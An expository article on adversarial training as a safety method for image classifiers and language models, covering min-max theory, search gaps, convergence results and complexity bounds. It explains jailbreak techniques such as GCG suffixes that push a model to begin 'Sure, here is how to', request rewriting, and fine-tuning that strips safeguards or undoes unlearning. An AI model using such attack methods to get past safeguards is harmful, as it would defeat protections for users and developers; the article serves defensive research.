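# The strength of the inner adversary in safety training

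## The attack inside the training loop and three ways it can fall short

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning model behave well on inputs chosen to make it fail. At each step of training, a search looks for an input that makes the current model misbehave, and the developer then adjusts the model so that this input stops working. Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) now use it on almost every state-of-the-art model, although attackers keep finding new attacks that work. Training can only repair the failures that the search finds, and nobody knows in advance how those compare with what a determined outsider will find later.

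In LLMs, developers usually add the search to one of two simpler kinds of safety training, refusal training or unlearning. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs (continues its training on this small, specialised set). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version with two terms in the loss, one that pushes the model toward the refusal and one that pushes it away from a harmful answer to the same request. The model may still have the knowledge needed to give that answer. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that the model can't help with, say, a biological weapon. In practice, it often suppresses the knowledge more than it removes it. *International AI Safety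 Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid unlearning.

Plain refusal training and unlearning contain no attack. They become adversarial training when the developer adds a search for attacks to the training loop. This search is called the inner adversary, or inner attack, and the weight update that follows it is the outer step. The attack set contains every change the attacker may make.

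### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution the examples come from, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\delta$ a change to the image, $S$ the attack set and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change in $S$ can cause on one image. Training looks for weights that make the average of this worst-case loss over all images small. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

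The attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, which makes this a min-max problem. If each had its own loss, it would be a bilevel problem. The min-max form is appealing because it guarantees that if the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no change in $S$ fools the model on that image. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, which a search may miss, and it applies only to changes in $S$.

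*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) writes the same objective for language models in terms of harm. The attacker rewrites a harmful request in any way the attack set allows, the model samples an answer, and a function $h$ equals 1 if the answer substantively helps with the original request and 0 otherwise. The developer wants weights that keep the expected value of $h$ low under the worst rewriting. Nobody can compute that worst rewriting exactly, so every real training run uses a particular attack instead.

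### One training step

The standard inner attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Take a photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, and let the attack set be every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues trained in this setting. PGD starts from a random point inside the set, so each pixel value begins with some offset between −8 and 8. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss, and moves every value by 2 in that direction. Then comes the projection: any offset that has left the permitted range goes back to its edge. In symbols,

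$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

with step size $\alpha = 2$ and $\Pi$ for the projection. (The search climbs the loss in spite of its name; it descends on the negative loss.) A pixel value that starts with an offset of 3 and keeps moving upward goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8.

The search stops after seven such rounds. The outer step then uses the altered image, with its correct label, in an ordinary weight update. When the same image comes up again, the search starts from a new random point, against a model that has since changed. Seven steps of size 2 cover a distance of 14, so a pixel change that starts at −8 cannot reach +8. The search is this short because each round requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and training runs the search for every image.

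A prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attack can't change it in arbitrarily small steps. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches over whole tokens instead. The attack appends a suffix to a harmful request and looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its answer with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is how to". At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It then picks a batch of single-token swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the best swap and repeats. It needs no projection because every swap yields another suffix of the same length. The outer step then trains the model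 to refuse the request with the suffix attached.

Running GCG inside a training loop takes a lot of computation. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did so in *HarmBench*. By Sheshadri and colleagues' count, that method took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, while their own took 9 times as many. Their method attacks the model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. It perturbs the activations at four layers to move them toward a harmful answer, then projects the perturbation back into a ball of limited size. Chatbot users can't do this, but the hope is that a model which withstands it will also withstand many text attacks that would push its activations in similar directions.

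An outsider who can download the weights can fine-tune the safeguard away without a clever prompt. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore use a simulated fine-tuning run as the inner attack. Starting from the current weights, the loop takes several training steps on harmful material and measures a safety loss at the resulting weights. The gradient of that loss then updates the original weights. Unlike the min-max formula, their objective averages over attacks sampled from a training collection instead of taking the maximum, so it can be low even if one attack in the collection still works well.

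### Counting harm

The usual measure for comparing attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates mostly count requests, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per request. These choices can make the same model look nearly safe or nearly defenceless. If a single try works 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 tries works is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

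The judge that decides whether an answer counts as harmful is a second source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates during the test could also shift the rate by up to 30%. A reported harm rate therefore means little without the number of tries and the judge used.

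### Three gaps

Hold the model fixed for a moment. Let $A$ be everything that real attackers can do and $S$ the attack set used in training. Let $h$ be the harm an attack achieves. Write $p$ for the point in $S$ that maximizes the training loss, and $q$ for the point that the loop actually found. The developer observes $h(q)$ and would like to know the maximum of $h$ over $A$. The difference splits into three parts:

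$$\max_{A} h - h(q) = \underbrace{\max_{A} h - \max_{S} h}_{\text{coverage gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{S} h - h(p)}_{\text{objective gap}} + \underbrace{h(p) - h(q)}_{\text{search gap}}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds for any model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer has 100 harmful requests and counts how many each kind of attack succeeds on. The points $p$ and $q$ differ from request to request.

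| Attack | Successes out of 100 | Gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack open to real attackers | 90 | |
| Best attack in the training attack set | 60 | 30 (coverage) |
| Attack that maximizes the training loss | 45 | 15 (objective) |
| Attack the loop found | 20 | 25 (search) |

The training loop reports 20 failures where the true figure is 90. A better search would close at most 25 of the missing 70.

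The coverage gap is the harm missed because real attackers can do things outside the training attack set. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may refuse a heavily optimized attack string but comply with the same request in the past tense or in another language. They attribute such failures to training data that covers too little of natural language, and distinguish this error from the error caused by an imperfect search. These two errors correspond roughly to the coverage and search gaps.

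An objective gap appears when the loss that the inner attack maximizes is a poor proxy for harm. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that this can happen even with a perfect search. In a ten-class version of their example, one altered image leaves the classifier with probability 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one other and 0.10 on each of the rest. Its answer is still right, and the cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class) is 2.21. A second altered image leaves 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a wrong one, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first image and misses the error. Zou and colleagues faced a similar problem with text when they designed GCG. If they had targeted only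 the first word of the answer, a suffix amounting to "Nevermind, tell me a joke" could have scored well, since the model would say "Sure" and then tell a joke.

Of the three gaps, the search gap appeared first in the literature. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity to an adversary" as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack reaches. A model can have high obscurity because its gradients no longer lead to failures that still exist, a condition known as gradient masking. The search gap is never negative when measured in loss, but it can be when measured in harm. A search that stops early may find a suffix with a mediocre loss that draws out a full harmful answer, while the suffix that maximizes the loss makes the model confidently begin "Sure, here is how to" and then refuse.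 The objective gap is never negative, but the coverage gap can be if training lets the adversary make moves that no real attacker can, such as editing hidden activations.

Whether a failure counts as a coverage gap or a search gap depends on how $S$ is defined. If the attack set $S$ contains every fine-tuning run of up to 500 steps, then an attacker who wins with 1,000 steps exposes a coverage gap, and one who wins in 500 with a better learning rate exposes a search gap. Hu and colleagues limit the number of steps in the inner attack but not the size of the perturbations, so the two gaps are hard to tell apart.

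In practice nobody can measure the first two rows of the table. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so developers run many attacks and count the requests on which at least one succeeds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with Hu and colleagues' method. GCG succeeded on 6 of 100 harmful requests. The strongest single attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 35. At least one attack succeeded on 44, so the real worst case is 44 or higher.

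### Strong enough to matter

So far the model has been held fixed, but the outer step changes it. Suppose the training in the example goes well, and the inner attack, which used to succeed on 20 requests, now succeeds on none. All the remaining harm then comes from the three gaps. The number of requests open to real attackers may have fallen from 90 to 5 because the model learned something general from the failures it trained on, or only to 85 because it learned to recognise those particular attacks. The developer can't tell which happened from the training log, because it records zero successful inner attacks in both cases.

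An inner adversary is strong enough to matter if training against it lowers harm under attacks that are stronger than it or different from it. The gaps need not be small at the start, and experiments with other attacks can test whether the training helps. Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers include both a failure and a success. When large changes to the images were permitted, networks trained against a one-step attack showed no robustness to PGD. The CIFAR-10 network trained against seven-step PGD classified 50.0% of images correctly under that attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a different kind of attack from the one used in training. GCG suffixes succeeded against Llama-3-8B, an open-weight chatbot model from Meta, 19.7% of the time before any extra training and 3.9% after plain refusal training. After training that added perturbations of embeddings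 (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) and hidden activations, the rate was 0.9%, although that training had included no GCG suffixes.

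## What min-max theory guarantees when the attack is imperfect

Experiments can show, one model at a time, whether training against an attack helped. Optimization theory aims for something more general: conditions under which a step against the attack that the search found also lowers the worst case over the whole attack set. Take one image $x$ with label $y$, and write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the loss under a change $\delta$. The worst-case loss on this image is

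$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}\, g(\theta,\delta).$$

The developer wants to lower $\phi$, but the outer step uses the gradient of $g$ at a single $\delta$.

### Danskin's theorem

It isn't obvious that this gradient is of any use. When the weights change, the best attack changes too, so $\phi$ depends on the weights both directly and through the attack. In the 1960s the mathematician John Danskin worked out how to differentiate such a maximum. His theorem requires that $S$ be nonempty and compact (for pixel changes, closed and bounded), that $g$ be differentiable in the weights for every $\delta$, and that this gradient vary continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $h$:

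$$\phi'(\theta,h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all changes that reach the maximum. If only one change $\delta^*$ reaches it, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is simply $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

A model with one weight shows why. Its loss is $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, where the weight $\theta$ and the attack $\delta$ are both between −1 and 1. The best attack is $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its slope is $\theta$. The theorem gives the same slope more directly, since the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ is $\delta$, which equals $\theta$ at the best attack. The best attack changes with the weight, but because it maximizes the loss, a small change in the attack has no first-order effect on the loss.

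So the developer can run the search, freeze the altered image and take an ordinary training step on it, without differentiating through the search. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the theorem to justify this method. It adds that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but that the method still works well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

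Neural networks also break the differentiability condition, because many of their units have kinks. A ReLU, for example, outputs zero for every negative input and has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues disregard this because the kinks have measure zero, so training will almost never land on one. PGD's search is approximate and stops at a local maximum, so they consider a smaller region $S'$ of the attack set in which that local maximum is the global one. The theorem applies inside $S'$, so the outer step should make progress against an adversary confined to $S'$.

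That gives up much of what the min-max objective was meant to guarantee, because the search determines $S'$ and the argument implies nothing about the rest of $S$. Shrinking the attack set from $S$ to $S'$ removes the search gap, but the harm the search missed becomes a coverage gap of the same size.

### A corollary that fails when attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues also drew a corollary for the case where several changes reach the maximum. They concluded that for any one of these changes, $\bar\delta$, the negative gradient there is a descent direction for the worst-case loss $\phi$, as long as the gradient isn't zero. In their proof, they set $h=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ in Danskin's formula. Since $\bar\delta$ is a maximizer, the slope of $\phi$ in direction $h$ is at least $h\cdot h$, which is positive. So $\phi$ rises along $h$, and they inferred that it falls along $-h$.

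The inference would be sound for a differentiable function, but $\phi$ can have a kink where attacks tie. The slope along $-h$ is then a separate maximum over the same set of attacks, and it can also be positive if another tied attack has a gradient that points the other way.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample. Volkan Cevher, who co-authored both this paper and Robey and colleagues' paper, goes through the counterexample in lecture slides. Let the loss be $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every attack gives a loss of zero, so the search may return $\delta=1$. The gradient there is 1, so an outer step of size $s$ moves the weight to $-s$, where the attack $\delta=-1$ gives a loss of $s$. The step has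 therefore raised the worst-case loss from zero to $s$, and a smaller learning rate reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it.

The slope of $|\theta|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero because the best attack jumps from one end of its range to the other. *Smoothness Analysis of Loss Functions of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) also identifies the constraint on the attack as one reason the loss is not smooth in the weights.

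In the counterexample, the weight $\theta=0$ is already the best one, so no direction could have lowered the worst case. With two weights, the failure can occur even when a better direction exists, as the example below shows. Near-ties also seem to be common in real training, even if exact ties are rare. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, while the changes that produced them lay about as far apart as random points in the attack set. They saw this as encouraging because it suggests that any starting point is about as good as another. It is less encouraging for the outer step, because it means that many different attacks are almost equally bad at the same time. Training also tends to create ties, since pushing down the highest loss brings it level with the next one.

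### Two tied attacks

Suppose a model has two weights and the attack set contains two attacks, each of which currently produces a loss of 1.00. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $(1,0)$ under the first attack and $(-2,1)$ under the second. For small steps, we can treat both losses as linear in the weights.

If the search returns the first attack, a step of size $s$ changes the weights by $(-s,0)$. This lowers the first loss by $s$ and raises the second by $2s$, so the worst-case loss rises by $2s$. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes more generally that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive to the others.

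This time a better direction exists. Mix the two gradients with weights $w$ and $1-w$, which gives $(3w-2,\ 1-w)$, and choose the mixture with the smallest length. The squared length is smallest at $w=0.7$, so the direction is

$$0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,\ 0.3).$$

A step of size $s$ against the shortest mixture of the two gradients lowers the first loss by $0.1s$. The second loss changes by $-s\,(-2\cdot 0.1+1\cdot 0.3)$, so it also falls by $0.1s$. For any number of tied attacks, stepping against the shortest mixture of their gradients lowers all the losses unless that mixture is zero. If it is zero, no direction lowers them all, as happens at $\theta=0$ in the counterexample.

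Latorre and colleagues built a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on the correct reading of the theorem. It considers several attacks when computing the outer step. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with the PGD baseline, and the method was more stable. According to the postprint of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, the faster rise came in networks with smooth activations and without batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations within each batch. With ReLUs and batch normalization, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

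Part of the reason may be that one bad step matters little if the next search finds the attack whose loss it raised. In the two-attack example, suppose that training takes ten steps of size 0.01 and that the search always returns the attack with the higher current loss. The first step, against the first attack, raises the second attack's loss to 1.02. The search then returns the second attack, and the next step lowers its loss to 0.97 and raises the first attack's loss to 1.01. In total, seven steps go against the first attack and three against the second. These are the proportions of the shortest mixture, and the weights end up exactly where ten steps along that mixture would have put them.

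Now let the search miss the second attack every time. All ten steps go against the first.

| Procedure, after ten steps | Loss, first attack | Loss, second attack | Worst loss the search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest mixture of both gradients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Perfect search, one attack per step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Search that misses the second attack | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The run with the broken search has by far the best training curve. Its reported loss falls by 0.10 while the true worst-case loss rises by 0.20. The rise does not appear in the log, because each step did improve the model against the attack it used.

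This can happen without an exact tie. If the first attack starts ahead by some margin, a single step against it lowers the worst case only when the step size is below half that margin. It can also happen when the search sometimes finds the second attack. In this example, the second loss falls over the long run only if more than two steps in seven are against that attack. A search that occasionally finds each kind of failure may therefore still be too weak, depending on how much harm the other steps do in between. PGD's random starting points help because they give the search a new chance of finding a different maximum each time an image comes up.

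### How close to the maximum is close enough

In the one-weight example with $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, an imperfect search does little harm. If the search returns $\delta=0.8\,\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the outer step has the right direction and 80% of the right length. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for larger models.

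They first needed a way to measure how good an attack is without knowing the true maximum. Their first-order stationarity criterion, for an attack $\hat\delta$, is

$$c(\hat\delta)=\max_{\delta\in S}\,(\delta-\hat\delta)\cdot\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta,\hat\delta)=r\,\lVert\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta,\hat\delta)\rVert_1-\hat\delta\cdot\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta,\hat\delta).$$

The second form holds when the attack may change each pixel value by at most $r$. The criterion $c$ is how much the loss could still rise within the attack set if its slope stayed the same. Suppose $r=8$ and the search has moved two pixel values by 8 and −4, where the slopes of the loss are 0.5 and −0.25. The first value is already at the limit in the direction that raises the loss. Moving the second on to −8 would add 4 times 0.25, so $c=1$. When $c=0$, the slopes show no allowed move that would raise the loss, so a gradient-based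 search stays where it is.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at several step sizes. In the last epoch (pass through the training data), the losses of the attacks had almost the same distribution for every step size, but the values of the criterion $c$ differed. The networks whose attacks had $c$ closer to zero were more robust.

For the theorem, let $\phi$ now be the worst-case loss averaged over the training images. Suppose every attack used in training has $c\le\tau$. With a suitable step size and enough steps $T$,

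$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\phi(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2M^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the worst-case loss starts above its minimum, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise from training on small batches, and $K$ measures how quickly the gradient of $\phi$ can change. $M$ bounds how much the weight gradient changes when the altered image changes, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves downward around the best attack.

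The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second remains because the attack is imperfect. If the loss curves downward with strength at least $\mu$ everywhere in the attack set, an attack with $c\le\tau$ lies within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the true maximizer. The weight gradient computed at that attack is then wrong by at most $M\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$. Halving $\tau$ therefore halves the bound on the squared error.

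The search for attacks needn't be perfect, and the damage from its errors shrinks smoothly as the search improves. But the guarantee bounds only the gradient of the worst-case loss, so training ends near a point where small weight changes stop helping, and the loss there may still be high. The guarantee also covers only the training images.

The main difficulty is the assumption behind $\mu$. Local strong concavity means that the loss, as a function of the attack, has a single peak in the permitted region around each image. This rules out ties, including the one in the two-attack example. It also conflicts with measurements by Mądry and colleagues, who found many separate maxima around an image. Along the line between two of them, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, which is impossible for a strongly concave function. Wang and colleagues describe the inner problem as generally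 non-concave, but they defend the assumption by citing a link to distributionally robust optimization, which studies worst-case changes to the data distribution.

Without concavity, an attack can score perfectly on the criterion and still miss a much higher loss. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) studies the function $\theta\delta-\delta^3/3$ with $\delta$ between −2 and 2. At $\theta=0$ and $\delta=0$, both slopes and the reported loss are zero, so the criterion and the outer step are zero too. Yet the attack $\delta=-2$ reaches a loss of $8/3$ at the same weight. A search that takes small gradient steps from a positive $\delta$ stalls near 0, while one that starts below 0 reaches $\delta=-2$. The weight that minimizes the true worst-case loss is $\theta=1$, where the attacks $\delta=-2$ and $\delta=1$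 both give a loss of $2/3$.

### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

The theorem gives no reason to use a precise attack at the very start of training, when the weights are far from where they will end up. Wang and colleagues found that precise attacks at the start can even reduce robustness. In a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10, they replaced PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and the PGD searches in the later epochs ended closer to a maximum.

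They then made the change gradual. Their schedule stops each PGD search as soon as $c$ falls below a threshold, which declines from 0.5 at the start to zero by epoch 100. The table below compares results for an eight-layer network and a much wider one. "Increasing steps" is an earlier schedule that strengthens the attack by giving PGD more steps over time. The last column uses an attack with a different loss, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

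| Network and training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, PGD throughout | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers, increasing steps | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight layers, declining threshold | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide, PGD throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide, increasing steps | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wide, declining threshold | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

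These gains are small, particularly against the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the eight-layer network, they seem to come mostly from better accuracy in general. Of the images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, about 60% are still classified correctly under 20-step PGD after standard training, and 59% after training with the declining threshold. The wide network did improve by this measure, from about 52% to 57%.

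The number of search steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. A search can overshoot, and the same number of steps leaves some images close to a maximum and others far from it, so a schedule based on steps gives the developer little control over how precise the attacks are. Wang and colleagues suspect that hard adversarial examples early in training keep a network from learning useful features, but their convergence theorem doesn't cover this conjecture. The experiments do support the idea that an attack too weak to rely on at the end of training may be the better choice at the beginning.

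### Small attack sets

The declining threshold helped less when Wang and colleagues limited pixel changes to 2 on the 255-point scale. They attribute this to the inner problem becoming more concave, and so easier to solve, as the attack set gets smaller. This happens because any smooth function looks like a straight line, or at worst a parabola, if we zoom in far enough, and both are easy to maximize.

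Ostrovskii and colleagues worked out how small is small enough. They replace the loss, as a function of the attack, with a Taylor approximation of order $k$ around a fixed point in the attack set, and solve that easier problem. With $k=0$ the approximation ignores the attacker's choice altogether. With $k=1$ it is linear, and with $k=2$ it includes curvature. Suppose the developer wants a point where the worst-case loss is stationary up to an error of order $\varepsilon$. The replacement is safe if the diameter of the attack set is at most of order

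$$\varepsilon\ \text{ for } k=0,\qquad \varepsilon^{2/(k+1)}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

They also show that this is nearly the best possible, by constructing problems with slightly larger attack sets in which the method stops at a point that is not close to stationary for the original problem.

The linear case explains why one-step attacks sometimes suffice. If the loss is linear and each pixel value has a fixed range, the worst change moves every value to one edge of its range, which is what the standard one-step attack does. Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that when they allowed only small changes, the one-step attack often produced nearly the same images as PGD and was a reasonable adversary to train against.

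The quadratic method uses curvature, which permits a larger attack set than the linear method but takes more computation. For an error 100 times smaller, the permitted diameter shrinks by a factor of 100 with the linear method and about 22 with the quadratic one. The number of gradient evaluations grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the linear method and $\varepsilon^{-13/3}$ for the quadratic one. The quadratic method also requires a spherical attack set and higher derivatives.

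Ostrovskii and colleagues give adversarial training as an application, arguing that an attack must be small to stay imperceptible. However, an imperceptible change can still be large by the theorem's measure. In the CIFAR-10 setting, where each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, two permitted changes can differ by 16/255 in each of the 3,072 values, which gives the attack set a diameter of about 3.5. Whether that counts as small depends on how smooth the network is. The result has no direct counterpart for text, because it requires a continuous, convex attack set, and the set of 20-token suffixes is neither.

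### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can always find a reasonable solution when the attack set is large and the loss has no helpful structure.

Minimization is comparatively easy because every successful step lowers the loss, so gradient descent must eventually slow down near a stationary point. A min-max problem has no such guarantee, because the defender's steps lower the loss and the attacker's raise it. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the function $\theta\delta$ from the counterexample to the corollary. If the defender takes gradient steps down while the attacker takes gradient steps up, with step size 0.1 and no bounds on $\theta$ or $\delta$, each simultaneous round increases the squared distance from the solution at $(0,0)$ by 1%, so the pair spirals outward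 forever.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) examines how hard it is to find a local min-max point, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by a short move. If the moves are extremely short, every pair qualifies. If they can span the whole domain, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. For an intermediate range of move lengths, a solution always exists, but the paper proves that finding one is PPAD-complete.

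PPAD is a class of search problems in which a simple argument guarantees a solution but gives no quick way to find it. The standard example uses a directed graph with one vertex for every string of, say, 100 bits, which is about $10^{30}$ vertices, too many to list. Instead, a short program takes any vertex and returns the one before it and the one after it. Each vertex has at most one of each, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. We know one vertex where a line begins. That line must end somewhere, so there is at least one other endpoint, and the task is to find one. Following the line works but could take about $10^{30}$ steps.

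A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria of general games. Computer scientists have looked for such algorithms for decades without success. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a lower bound, with no unproved assumptions, for algorithms that can only query the function's values and gradients. In the worst case, the number of queries they need is exponential in at least one of the dimension, the desired precision and two measures of how fast the function varies. For local minimization, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the smoothness constant divided by the permitted error.

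Their hardness proof used coupled constraints, under which one player's options depend on what the other chooses. It therefore did not cover adversarial training, where the permitted pixel changes are the same whatever the weights are. For several years it remained possible that the problem was easy under product constraints, in which each player has a fixed set of options. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player picks numbers between 0 and 1, so it is not easy unless every problem in PPAD is.

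The earlier proofs used the coupling to keep the two players' choices close together. Without the coupling, rewarding one player for imitating the other doesn't work, because the players have opposite goals and the other would gain by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni get around this by combining two PPAD-hard problems. Their function encodes the first, and any local min-max point that fails to respect that encoding contains a solution to the second, so finding a local min-max point always solves one of the two.

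These results are about worst-case functions. They show that no efficient method works for every smooth loss, unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, but they don't show that the losses of neural networks contain such functions. Plain gradient descent is also hard in the worst case. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg and two colleagues proved that finding its fixed points is complete for a class inside PPAD. In Nautilus' *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm*, Goldberg says there is "a kind of worst-case hardness to it that is worth knowing ...", but developers still train networks with gradient descent every day.

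The comparison is limited because gradient descent reaches moderate precision quickly even in the worst case and is hard only at very fine precision, while min-max problems are already hard at moderate precision. It is more reassuring that Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD attacks fall steadily throughout training. But the loss also fell in the example with the broken search, so this is evidence that training works against PGD, but not of what other searches would find. A local min-max point also isn't quite what a safety developer needs. It can be a poor solution when the attacker's best option is far away, and a model can have a low worst-case loss without being at one.

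### Perfect attacks and cycling

Training can fail even if the search always finds the true maximum. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which the attacker finds the best attack on the current classifier, the developer finds the best classifier for the attacked data, and the two repeat these steps. The paper proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier on simple data with some features that withstand the attack and some that don't. The same game has a unique stable pair of choices (a Nash equilibrium), in which the classifier is provably robust.

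An example with one fragile feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by up to 2. If the classifier treats high values as a sign of a cat, the attacker moves cats down to −1 and dogs up to 1. The developer retrains on this data, and the classifier learns that low values mean cat. The attacker's best response is now to push cats up to 3 and dogs down to −3, and retraining on that data restores the original rule. Although both sides respond optimally each time, the classifier alternates between the two rules forever and never reaches the robust solution, which is to ignore the feature.

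Smaller outer steps would help in this case. If each attack changed the weight on the feature only slightly, the weight would shrink toward zero and then fluctuate around it. PGD training takes small steps of this kind and reruns the search before each one. A developer who collects a batch of attacks, fine-tunes until none of them works and only then looks for new ones is closer to the game that Balcan and colleagues analyse. That developer could go through many rounds, stopping every attack in each batch, without improving the worst case.

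## Bilevel theory: when attacker and defender optimize different losses

Min-max theory assumes that the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. Many inner attacks don't fit this description. GCG looks for suffixes that make an affirmative opening likely, while the developer cares about harmful answers. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model minimizes a training loss of their own choosing. A bilevel problem gives each side its own function. The defender has a loss $f(\theta,\delta)$, the attacker has an objective $a(\theta,\delta)$, and the developer wants to solve

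$$\min_\theta\ f(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))\qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S} a(\theta,\delta).$$

*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes this structure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The developer leads by fixing the weights, and the attacker follows. A min-max problem is the special case $a=f$.

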